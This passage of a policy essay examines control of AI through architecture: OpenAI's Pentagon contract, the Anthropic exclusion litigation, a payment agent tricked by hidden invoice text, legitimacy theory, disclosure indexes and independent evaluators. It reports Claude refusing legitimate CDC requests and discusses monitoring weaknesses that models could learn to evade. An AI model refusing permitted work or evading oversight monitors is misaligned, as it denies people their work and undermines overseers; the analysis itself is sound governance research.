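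An access rule may do more than the classifier to prevent surveillance. The Department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Software can enforce this rule by refusing those agencies' accounts, without judging users' intent, but the rule doesn't stop surveillance by other parts of the Department.

### Does cloud hosting keep a model out of weapons?

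OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would require running a model on an edge device, which its agreement doesn't allow. This argument applies well to a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio link, or to a missile that must make corrections within milliseconds.

Many other roles don't need the model on board. A cloud model could pick targets from satellite images and send their coordinates to a drone before launch. It could also write targeting software that the drone runs by itself. Cloud hosting therefore prevents the model from running on board a weapon, but the model can still contribute in these other ways unless OpenAI's classifiers or the contract stop it.

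The contract is narrower than OpenAI's stated prohibition. OpenAI says there will be "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Under the contract, the system is barred from acting to "independently direct" them only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The Pentagon directive it cites requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons. A model that recommends targets for an officer to approve would probably comply with the contract, even if the officer spent only two seconds reviewing each target.

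OpenAI also says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today," so relaxing them later wouldn't loosen the limits. But in the clauses it published, the weapons directive is the only Department policy with a date. The Department's lawyers could argue that "applicable law" elsewhere means whatever law applies when someone uses the system.

In July, OpenAI published broader principles for national security work. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its contracts do not allow the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If the February wording still applies, that statement describes OpenAI's policy more accurately than the contract.

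### What if the customer objects?

OpenAI can block requests and update its classifiers, and it can end the contract if the Department violates it. The published clauses don't specify who decides when a classifier blocks something the Department considers lawful. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but the Department can cite the phrase "all lawful purposes."

The Department has already tried to influence how often models refuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released after a lawsuit, in which the Department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says it rejected that clause and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer told the reporter that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Even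 by OpenAI's account, the Department asked for a change in the model's behavior that the Department couldn't make alone.

Because OpenAI hosts its model, it could change a classifier during an operation. The Department accused Anthropic of having this kind of power, but Anthropic couldn't alter Claude Gov. The Department's fear of interference would therefore be a better reason to avoid OpenAI's arrangement than to exclude Anthropic, unless the Department trusted OpenAI more.

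Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached a similar view of the Anthropic dispute on August 27. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was a lack of trust. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the supply chain statute. She added that the Department was free to choose another vendor.

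Thayer (2026) defended the Department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses." That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's February order did.

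The Department had also excluded Claude under a 2018 procurement security law. Anthropic challenged that exclusion in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears cases under that law. In April, the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

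On September 25, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that Claude presented a national security risk covered by the law. At a hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description would apply equally to OpenAI's models.

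The two rulings concern different statutes, so Lin's decision doesn't cancel the exclusion the appeals court upheld. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

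Any vendor now has to expect that it could lose far more than one contract if it refuses the Department, and being able to shut off its system doesn't help it much if it can't bear those losses. The furniture maker could cancel its subscription if it disliked a developer's rules, but it couldn't order other companies to stop dealing with the developer. The Department was also a customer, but it used its powers as a public authority in a dispute with its supplier.

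### Many hands

The military dispute also shows how little each party may know. In its memo, the Department complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The complaint turned out to be about a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor that supported the Department's operations. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about reliability, legality or something else. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. A developer that can't see how a customer uses its model has to ask, but the Department treated a question as evidence of hostility.

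This is part of the many-hands problem that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Responsibility, control and knowledge are split among many parties, so no party has a complete view of the risk.

The fraudulent timber invoice from earlier is a civilian example. The bank might see that the fraudster's account is three days old and has received money from six companies. The real supplier knows it hasn't changed banks. The developer knows what kinds of hidden text its model tends to follow, and the furniture maker knows which account number is in its register. The right party could stop the payment if it learned any of these facts in time. Even the agent's instructions may come from several companies, and Neumann and colleagues note that these companies often can't fully see what the others have written.

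The AI Act tries to address this by requiring companies to pass information down the supply chain. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a deployer also needs the technical means to monitor and override its agent. The company that makes the furniture maker's payment tool might not count as a provider of either a model or an AI system, in which case the Act would hardly apply to it. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts with such suppliers, and the AI Office may write voluntary model contract terms.

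They suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report under the Act. This could reveal that many deployers are having the same problem with one tool, which no single deployer would notice. But pooling would be too slow to save the €48,000. To do that, the bank would need to warn the furniture maker directly or hold the payment.

### Nadella's case for the deployer

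Another response is to give most of the control to whoever deploys the agent. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be influenced by an attacker. In his view, an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

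Companies already have ways of handling such insiders. A careful company doesn't let one clerk both add a supplier and approve its first payment, however good the clerk's references are. The furniture maker could apply the same rule to its agent without knowing anything about the model's training. It also knows its suppliers and bears the loss if the agent pays the wrong one, so it has the information and the incentive to set sensible limits. Microsoft sells software for managing agents' identities and access, which gives Nadella a commercial reason to favor this approach, but the argument is sound for harms that fall on the deployer.

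It also lets the furniture maker stop one agent, whereas a developer that withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, stops everybody's. Broadband Breakfast reports that OpenAI supports legal requirements for "effective shutdown controls" and that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant. A deployer's switch may well be redundant if the deployer can revoke every password the agent has.

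A deployer still can't check everything. It has to rely on the developer to say when a hosted model has changed, and a small company may have nobody who can read the logs.

A deployer's controls mainly protect the deployer. The Department of War, for example, tested each new Claude Gov model before use, and Anthropic could neither watch the Department's use nor interfere with it. This protected the Department from a faulty or disloyal model, but not Americans from surveillance by the Department. Protecting them would require a court, Congress or a vendor willing to lose the contract to hold some of the control.

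## Is control by architecture legitimate?

The furniture maker's suppliers have no say in the rules of its permission gate, although those rules affect when they get paid. People whose location records the Department of War might search also have no say in OpenAI's classifiers. Legal scholars object to this kind of power even when its holders use it well.

The word *legitimate* has two meanings in this debate. Power is morally legitimate if the people who hold it have a right to it, and sociologically legitimate if the people subject to it believe that they do. Power can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. For example, putting censorship into law can make it more acceptable to the public without giving anyone a right to censor. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where respondents regarded even online censorship as more legitimate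 when it took the form of law, even though there were no independent courts or guaranteed rights.

### The option to disobey

The law professor Roger Brownsword uses the term *technological management* for control that removes the option to disobey. A car that can't exceed the speed limit is an example, whereas a speeding fine leaves a driver free to speed and pay. *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (Brownsword, 2006) uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to show what people might lose under such control. In the novel, the state uses aversion therapy to stop a violent teenager named Alex from committing crimes, and a chaplain protests that the treatment has also stopped Alex from making moral choices.

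The chaplain's argument, as Brownsword develops it, has three premises:

1. Living a moral life means doing the right thing because it is right.
2. People can do that only if they could also have done wrong.
3. Technological management removes the wrong option.

People under technological management may therefore behave perfectly without ever acting morally. Brownsword adds that citizens normally influence the moral character of their community by having a say in the rules and then by deciding whether to follow them. In a community run entirely by technology, an elite would design the environment and everyone else would lose both kinds of influence.

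Control by architecture also prevents justified disobedience. Someone who thinks a law is unjust can break it openly and use the trial to argue against it. Brownsword quotes Lessig's observation that in a well-implemented system "there is no civil disobedience," because a person who wants to get past a password prompt has to enter the password.

The obvious reply is that Alex's victims matter more than Alex's moral development. Brownsword accepts much of this, since nobody can lead a moral life without being alive, and considers two compromises. The first would use technology only to catch offenders. Everyone could still choose, but if detection were almost certain, most people would obey out of fear, and punishment could not bring back a murder victim. The second would make only the most serious crimes impossible. This would protect people, but it would remove choice where respect for others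 matters most. Brownsword reached no firm conclusion in 2006, but *Law, technology, and society* (Brownsword, 2020) proposed a ranked scheme for judging whether regulation, including regulation by technological measures, is legitimate.

The part of the argument about moral character seems weak for most of the constraints around AI. A clerk who can't send €48,000 to an unverified account loses few chances to act virtuously. The part about disobedience is stronger, because it applies whenever a rule is wrong, and the people who write rules can't always tell in advance which ones will be wrong.

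### Room for interpretation

The law professor Mireille Hildebrandt is concerned about what happens to argument under control by architecture. Modern law consists of written text that people can read in different ways, so someone has to interpret it, and anyone it affects can dispute the interpretation. *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from Hildebrandt's research project COHUBICOL, traces this arrangement to the printing press, which made interpretation central to law and created a need for independent courts to settle disputes. Because the courts have the last word, neither a legislature nor an agency can be "king of their own decisions," as COHUBICOL's *LAW and CS in a Constitutional Democracy* (2022) puts it.

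Code bypasses the legal process because, as Grimmelmann noted, nobody can argue with a program for an exception. Hildebrandt's *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* includes democratic participation in lawmaking and people's ability to contest the law's effects among the values at stake.

Hildebrandt also distinguishes law written in code from automated decisions based on data. Sileno (2021) summarizes this as the difference between logical and statistical closure, where logic ends the argument in the first case and statistics in the second. The permission gate and the fraud classifier differ in much the same way, since only the gate has a written rule that a supplier could dispute.

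One reply is that interpretation still happens, because a programmer has to interpret a rule before coding it and a court may review the result afterward. Ződi and Bódig (2025) explain in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that Hildebrandt looks for ways to build legal protection and opportunities for challenge into technical systems. COHUBICOL also finds that some projects for writing legal rules as code could strengthen legal protection. The objection therefore applies mainly to systems that make the programmer's reading final. For example, a person enforcing the rule about ties in Wiles's experiment could have listened to someone who pointed out that they were wearing one.

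### Constraints that nobody notices

People can only argue about a rule if they know somebody made one. In *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Tien imagines a neighborhood where drug dealers use coin payphones because the police can't trace the calls to their homes. Somebody removes the payphones. Other residents may see only an inconvenience and not realize that anyone was trying to control behavior.

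This matters because enforcement normally produces feedback. Police and prosecutors have to accuse people in public, and if a rule seems unjust, the accusations may lead to protest or repeal. They can also choose not to enforce a rule against someone it was never meant for. Removing a payphone requires no accusations and allows no exceptions, so a mistaken constraint can remain in place indefinitely.

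Tien's deeper worry is about how norms form. A norm needs common knowledge, meaning that people know what others do and know that others know it too. Closing a phone booth's door shows everyone nearby that the caller wants privacy, and the US Supreme Court relied partly on that gesture when it protected such calls in 1967. Tien asks what would have happened if the government had persuaded telephone companies to remove the doors, or had never allowed them. Callers could not have shown in this way that they expected privacy, and courts might have concluded that they didn't expect any.

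The law professor Neal Katyal, whom Tien cites as an opponent, thinks critics exaggerate the problem, since police also rely on informants and undercover officers the public never sees. Tien concedes that much ordinary law is obscure, including farm subsidies and tax breaks. But a taxpayer can look up a tax break, whereas residents have no reason to look for a decision about the payphones if they don't realize anyone made one.

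How well this fits AI depends on the constraint. Users notice refusals, and Fable 5 notified them when it sent their questions to a weaker model. They are much less likely to notice that a filter has removed a supplier from an agent's search results. If every company's purchasing agent used the same filter, buyers might come to think the remaining suppliers were the whole market.

### Good results without authority

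Abiri argues that people may reject a company's authority even if it publishes its rules and the rules work well. In this argument, *alignment* is about whether an AI system pursues the right goals safely. Legitimacy is about who had the right to choose those goals, so better performance doesn't establish it.

Abiri's evidence comes mainly from social media. Platforms made it easier for people to reach a wide audience, but many users began to question why a few companies should decide whose speech others see. Meta responded by creating an Oversight Board, which reviews some of its content decisions and publishes its reasons, as a court does. Abiri thinks such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but they can justify only how Meta uses its power, not its right to hold that power. The same limit applies to an AI developer that writes a "constitution" for its models without any public procedure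 for adopting or changing it.

Companies routinely make rules, and nobody expects the furniture maker to seek public approval for its payment limit. Abiri allows for this by requiring public rulemaking only for systems that meaningfully affect speech, access to opportunities, or legal and administrative decisions. The option of switching to a competitor also helps justify a company's control for some customers, but not for an applicant rejected by an employer's AI system, because the applicant never chose the system.

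Abiri proposes *public constitutional AI* as a remedy. A community would adopt a model's governing rules through a public procedure, publish the reasons for them and periodically revise the rules. Representative groups of citizens might hear opposing arguments and deliberate, and the responsible institution would have to adopt their recommendations or explain why not. Engineers would translate the rules into prompts and guardrails, and auditors could compare these with the public text.

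This would make it clearer who wrote the rules, but even a model with a democratically written constitution might not follow it, and could treat people in ways that nobody voted for.

### Is code replacing law?

Some scholars expect technological management to displace law altogether, and the legal theorist William Lucy has written of "the death of law." Ződi and Bódig disagree. They define normative guidance as influencing people through expectations those people can choose to meet, so guidance is normative only while "non-compliance remains a practicable option."

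By that definition, a constraint that nobody can break doesn't guide the people it constrains, but it does involve guiding somebody else. Ződi and Bódig take up Brownsword's example of golf carts that use GPS and cannot leave a set path. The old rule guided golfers on where to drive, while the new arrangement guides whoever sets up the carts, just as the AI Act's marking duty guides companies, which can still disobey it.

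Ződi and Bódig also point out that law was becoming more technical long before computers. Building and vehicle standards specify in detail what people must do, and leave less for courts to decide afterward than accident law does. Many of these standards are easy to turn into checklists and then into software. Companies that use the software still depend on property and commercial law, so code becomes one more way of controlling behavior within the legal system.

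Their account gives good reasons to doubt that law is dying, but it is less reassuring about how well law will control code. They acknowledge that regulators often lack the money and expertise they need, and that courts and regulators intervene only sporadically on online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and handle complaints, but it lets them decide, for example, how much freedom of expression their rules allow.

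The account also doesn't give the golfer back any choice. If someone collapses on the far side of the grass and the cart won't leave the path, the golfer can't break the rule, even for a good reason. The golf club remains answerable to a court, but that is little help to the golfer, who needs a way to make an exception.

### When the constrained party is a machine

A gate that stops the furniture maker's agent from paying an invoice probably takes no moral choice away from the agent. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, argue that control by architecture especially suits systems that can't receive a rule and answer for breaking it. A median barrier stops a car regardless of what the driver knows or intends. Architecture also puts the moral responsibility on the people who design the constraint, and avoids pretending that a machine has accepted a duty. Hu and Rong write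 about AI on decentralized networks, where there may be nobody else to hold responsible, but these reasons also apply to an agent with an ordinary owner.

If an AI system ever became a moral agent, the chaplain should worry about its training before the gate. Alex's therapy changed what he could bring himself to do, so it resembles training much more than a gate.

For now, the serious moral questions concern the people who act through the agent or depend on it. The gate can stop a clerk from paying a supplier the clerk knows to be honest, leaving the supplier unpaid. Brownsword's and Hildebrandt's arguments apply to both, even though the company designed the gate to constrain a machine.

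Replacing a clerk with an AI agent may remove more moral choice than putting a gate on the agent's payments. Suppose a manager wants to delay payments to a supplier that reported unsafe working conditions. A clerk might refuse or warn the supplier. An agent might carry out the instruction, and a gate that checks account numbers and amounts wouldn't stop it. *Law-Following AI* raised the same concern about governments using AI to replace officials who sometimes refuse unlawful orders. An architecture with many safeguards against the agent can therefore still have none against the person instructing it.

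### An honest supplier who can't get paid

Suppose a small company that makes hinges moves to a new workshop, changes banks and gets a new phone number. It emails the furniture maker a €9,000 invoice with the correct new account details. It needs the money by Friday to pay its four workers.

The agent proposes the payment, and the gate denies it because the account doesn't match the register. The agent then proposes updating the register, so the gate sends the request to a clerk. The clerk calls the phone number on file, but it no longer works. The software accepts a new account only if the clerk records a successful call to that number, so the clerk can't approve the change. The hinge maker doesn't get paid, even though every part of the system worked as designed.

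The agent shouldn't be able to make an exception to the block, because a fraudster could talk it into one. Who else can make exceptions depends on where the block is.

| What blocks the payment | Who can make an exception | Can the hinge maker ask them directly? |
|---|---|---|
| The furniture maker's gate | Anyone to whom the company has given an override | Yes |
| A fixed rule in the payment software | The software company, perhaps only by changing the rule for all its customers | No, the furniture maker has to ask |
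| The bank's fraud check | Authorized bank staff | Probably not, since the furniture maker is the customer |
| A classifier on the developer's servers | The developer, if it has any procedure for single cases | No, and the furniture maker may struggle too |

When Claude refused legitimate requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the agency was in a position like the one in the last row, and it needed Anthropic's help. The hinge maker has less influence than the CDC, and it has only until Friday. It could sue the furniture maker for late payment, but a court would award damages long after the workers needed their wages.

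The furniture maker could let its finance director override the gate after someone visits the workshop and checks the owner's identity. The gate would then become a rule again for the director, who could break it for a good reason and answer for the decision later. In Ződi and Bódig's terms, non-compliance would again be practicable for the director but still impossible for the agent.

Fraudsters will ask for exceptions too. Suppose the gate blocks 200 payments a year, of which 196 are genuine and 4 are frauds averaging €48,000. If the director approves 90 percent of the genuine payments and mistakenly approves 5 percent of the frauds, then:

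- About 176 genuine payments go through (0.90 × 196).
- The furniture maker can expect to lose €9,600 a year (0.05 × 4 × €48,000).

That is about €54 for each honest payment released, plus the director's time. The hinge maker would gladly pay €54 to avoid missing its payroll. But the furniture maker pays for the override while its suppliers get most of the benefit, so it may decide a strict gate is good enough. Liability law addresses the same problem when a company saves money by leaving out a safeguard, except that here the safeguard causes the harm.

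### What would make such a gate legitimate?

Hu and Rong set four conditions for governing through architecture. They developed them for blockchain protocols, which can be very hard to change once people rely on them, but the conditions are also useful for other systems.

- *Legitimacy* requires some acceptable source of authority for the people who design the constraint. A building code authorizes a fire exit, for example. (This is narrower than legitimacy as a whole, which depends on all four conditions.)
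- *Contestability* requires ways to challenge, revise and override the design, such as an upgrade process or a date on which a rule expires.
- *Transparency* requires an explanation, in ordinary language, of what the system does and which values and tradeoffs it contains. Publishing the source code is not enough.
- *Non-domination* requires that nobody can use control of the architecture to exercise arbitrary power over others. Both sides in the military dispute feared this kind of power.

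Abiri's three principles cover much of the same ground, but focus more on what the people affected can recognize and use. *Integration* means making important rules in institutions that a community already accepts as authoritative, such as a legislature or a supervised professional body. *Familiarity* means presenting rules and reasons in forms people know, with stable terms and a record of changes, so that they can predict what will happen to them. *Contestation* means that people can have a decision reviewed by someone impartial, with a deadline, an explanation and a real remedy. The reviewer needs guaranteed access to the relevant records, and the company shouldn't be able to choose which cases the reviewer hears.

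The main problem in the hinge maker's case is contestation. The furniture maker has ordinary authority over its own money, and it could explain its bank-account rule in two sentences. But the clerk can't act on better evidence, and nobody else is assigned to review the case.

Abiri also says that a lack of response should not count as a denial. This conflicts with the common security practice of denying a request when nobody answers. Besanson's purchasing agent, for example, denies a large order if nobody answers within 600 seconds. Denial is the safer default when the alternative is letting an unreviewed payment leave the company, but applying it to appeals would let a company reject every complaint by ignoring it. A system can satisfy both concerns if it holds the payment while a named person has to answer the appeal by a deadline, and sends the case to someone more senior if that person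 misses it.

Governments already face a similar legal requirement. *Due process* generally requires the state to give people notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something important, such as a benefit they are entitled to. The law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation undermines these safeguards and that agencies need new ones for decisions and rules made by code. Abiri summarizes later work by Citron and Ryan Calo on the problems that arise without such safeguards. Agencies have cut off benefits through opaque decisions and issued results without understandable reasons. They can also change policy by updating a model instead of inviting public comment, and they may keep too few records for a court to review.

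Technological due process would help someone whose benefits a government system had stopped, but it would do little for the hinge maker, because constitutional due process restrains governments and not private customers. Legislatures can extend similar duties to companies, as the EU did for online platforms. A full hearing for every blocked invoice would be excessive, but a rule that businesses must name a person who can correct a wrongly blocked payment would cost little and be easy to check.

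### Do the other levers do better?

Architecture looks worse than it should if critics compare a badly designed gate with an ideal court. The table compares the levers as people usually encounter them, using similar questions for each.

| Question | Runtime controls | Training | Liability | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorized the rule? | Usually a company, sometimes a legislature | The developer | A legislature or court | No one in particular |
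| Can people disobey? | Only through an override or a way around it | Sometimes, by rewording a request | Yes, and risk paying damages | Yes, and risk disapproval |
| Who can make an exception? | Whoever holds the override, if there is one | The model itself, unpredictably | A judge or jury, or the injured party by not suing | Other members of the group |
| Can people learn the rule? | If the operator explains it | They can read the developer's aims, but not the learned rule | From statutes and judgments, but rarely from settlements | Mostly by taking part |

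Liability does well on most of these questions. It lets a company depart from usual practice and defend its reasons before an independent judge. But these advantages depend on cases reaching a judge. *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution* (Cohen, 2021) describes how companies have moved many small disputes into private systems, while parties to large cases manage settlements under only nominal court supervision. These processes, like the Character.AI settlements, seldom produce published opinions that others can cite. Someone with a €9,000 claim may not find a lawsuit worth the expense.

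Norms leave more room for disobedience than any other lever, and people who break them can start an argument that changes them. But a community can shame someone without hearing their side, and nobody has a duty to correct the judgment if it is wrong. The norms that restrain AI developers come largely from a small circle of companies, employees and researchers. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, people outside the company could criticize the decision but couldn't vote on it or appeal it. By Abiri's principle of integration, that promise had little more public authority than a classifier does.

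Training raises the same problem of authority as a private gate, because a developer decides what to reward and users have to accept the result. But training leaves some room for interpretation, since a user can explain an unusual situation to a model and the model may respond sensibly. The hinge maker might persuade a well-trained agent that its new account was real, though a skilled fraudster might persuade the agent too. If the agent wrongly refused, the furniture maker could try new instructions, but it couldn't change the training for one invoice. A gate that a named person can override would give the hinge maker a better chance of getting paid by Friday.

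## Can the public see the rules that the architecture enforces?

The hinge maker would know that the payment hadn't arrived, but might not know that a gate had compared two account numbers and blocked it. Lessig thought hidden rules were a problem for democracy because a government that regulates through code can avoid responsibility for what it does.

### Lessig's argument and a critic

When a legislature orders people to do something, they know who gave the order and can vote for representatives who will repeal it. Lessig argued that this check fails if people don't realize the government is behind a constraint. One example is the rule at issue in *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court case. The Reagan administration opposed abortion but could not ban it, so it barred doctors in the family planning clinics it funded from discussing abortion as an option, and had them tell anyone who asked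 that the subject was beyond the scope of the program. Patients would have dismissed government warnings posted in the clinics as politics, but under this rule many would have concluded that their own doctor was steering them away from abortion.

Lessig expected software to make this kind of concealment easier. AOL, an early online service, limited some chat rooms to 23 people. It could just as well have chosen 230, but users would probably have assumed the limit was technical, whereas drivers can tell that a speed bump outside an airport terminal was put there deliberately.

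Governments can influence AI in a similarly hidden way. The Department of War asked OpenAI for a model that rarely refused, a request OpenAI says it rejected. This became public only after a lawsuit. If OpenAI had agreed, users would have noticed only that the model seldom refused.

In *Demystifying Lessig*, Mayer-Schönberger (2008) objected that Lessig overvalues transparency. He reads Lessig as treating society as a market in which people choose well if they have options and know as much as whoever they deal with. Economists of the Austrian school, such as Friedrich Hayek, think instead that unequal information helps drive innovation, because companies look for discoveries when they can profit from knowing something first. Forcing them to share what they find weakens that incentive.

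This is a good argument for letting a developer keep its training methods secret, but a poor answer to the *Rust* example, where the hidden fact was that the government had given an order. Mayer-Schönberger also criticizes Lessig for reducing democracy to informed choice when it should include taking part in decisions. That criticism applies to AI too, because a supplier who could read every line of the furniture maker's gate would know what to complain about but would still have no say in the rules.

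### What developers disclose

A company can easily hide its system prompts, classifier thresholds, permission rules, rerouting to another model, and the dates it changed any of these. Two academic indexes measure how much companies publish. Both describe 2025, so some companies may have improved since.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The 2024 average was 58, but 55 of the indicators were new and others had become stricter, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that companies published less. However, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Stanford CRFM's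 *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 widely used agents using public documents and correspondence with companies. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code was the only agent with all eight. A blank entry means that a customer can't check whether a safeguard exists. It doesn't prove that the safeguard is missing, because the researchers did not test the agents.

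Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, according to Neumann and colleagues, and many instruct their models not to reveal them. At least three of the 13 companies in the transparency index, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM, disclose a default prompt for some product. They earned all four points for openness about model behavior, one of which is for disclosing the prompt. Mistral earned none.

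Classifier thresholds are harder to find, and none of the 100 indicators covers them. Seven companies publish "risk thresholds," but these are the levels of danger at which a company would restrict or withhold a model. A company can report a filter's effects without giving its threshold, as Anthropic did when it said how often Fable 5 switched to a weaker model. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their models' safety measures worked, and none of the 13 companies gave outsiders enough detail to repeat such tests.

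The indicators don't cover rerouting either. In September 2025, ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a different model, but ChatGPT did not clearly notify users when it switched. After complaints, Nick Turley, then the head of ChatGPT, said on X that OpenAI was testing a safety router for emotional and sensitive topics. The router switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Fable 5's automatic notices are better, because a user has to suspect a switch before thinking to ask.

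Permission rules vary widely, and so does the information about them. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for nine of the 30 agents and no documented guardrails for another nine. Four agents required approval for risky steps such as logging in or paying. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Companies that sell tools for building agents often leave the guardrails to their customers, so even complete documentation from a vendor would not show what guardrails those customers put in place.

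All 13 companies in the transparency index publish a log of changes to their models. At least six, including Amazon and Meta, have no published system for numbering and retiring versions, so customers may struggle to tell which version they are using. A log of model releases may also omit a recent change to a classifier.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

Neumann and colleagues list the usual reasons for keeping prompts secret: protecting proprietary information, making attacks harder and preserving safety constraints. The security argument is right for some details. For example, the timber fraudster's invoice was just under the furniture maker's payment limit, and publishing that limit would let other fraudsters keep their invoices under it too.

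Publishing the bank-account rule would do much less harm. The furniture maker could announce that it pays only accounts in its register, and that it phones the supplier's number on file before changing an account. A fraudster who read this would still have to tamper with the register or take over the supplier's phone. Cryptographers have followed a similar principle since Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it in 1883. They design a system to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

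People can also discover secret rules by testing a system. Suppose a bank's agent has a secret refund limit, a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,000. A customer who halves the remaining range with each request can find the limit in at most ten tries, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The secret will last longer if the bank notices the pattern and suspends the account.

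Participants in Anthropic's public test of its classifiers knew the forbidden questions, so the test is some evidence that a filter can withstand attacks for days even when attackers know what it blocks. Wan and colleagues similarly think that companies can describe how they protect model weights from theft, in the detail their scoring requires, with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies do so, including Anthropic and Google, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

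A company can therefore publish a rule, its purpose and a way to appeal without revealing exactly what sets it off.

| What may be hidden | What the company could publish | What it might keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | What the system should and shouldn't do, and who decided | Confidential business details |
| Classifier | The subjects it covers, why, and how often it blocks harmless requests | The threshold and training examples |
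| Rerouting | A notice of each switch, naming the new model | The exact signal that triggered it |
| Permission rule | What it checks and who can override it | The amounts that trigger extra checks |
| Change | The date and the likely effect on users | Details of a flaw until the fix is in place |

Protecting trade secrets is an even weaker reason to hide the rules themselves. A competitor could use a classifier's training data, but it gains nothing from learning that customers can appeal to a named person. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a lot and still sell AI, although IBM probably has less to protect than the companies building the most advanced models. It also sells mainly to businesses, which want more information about a model before they depend on it.

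### Letting inspectors in

People can't tell from a published rule whether the company is enforcing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's bioweapon filters were off for contractor chats for eleven months before it disclosed the lapse in August 2026. The public knew that Anthropic used such filters but couldn't see that they weren't running on these chats. An inspector with access to the company's systems might have found out sooner.

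On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees'. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that they received company hardware and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

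Even a confidential document can change an inspector's view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked for METR under an earlier arrangement and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

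The reviewers judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that were missing from the public version. Anthropic had withheld specific weaknesses to keep them out of search indexes and training data, since a future model could learn from a published list how to avoid being caught. That is a strong reason for secrecy, but it also meant that readers of the public report alone would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. This will matter more as models improve, because the review's main reason for calling the risk low will then no longer apply.

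Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review. METR reports that Anthropic did neither, and that the company's feedback led only to minor changes. Anthropic redacted much more of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

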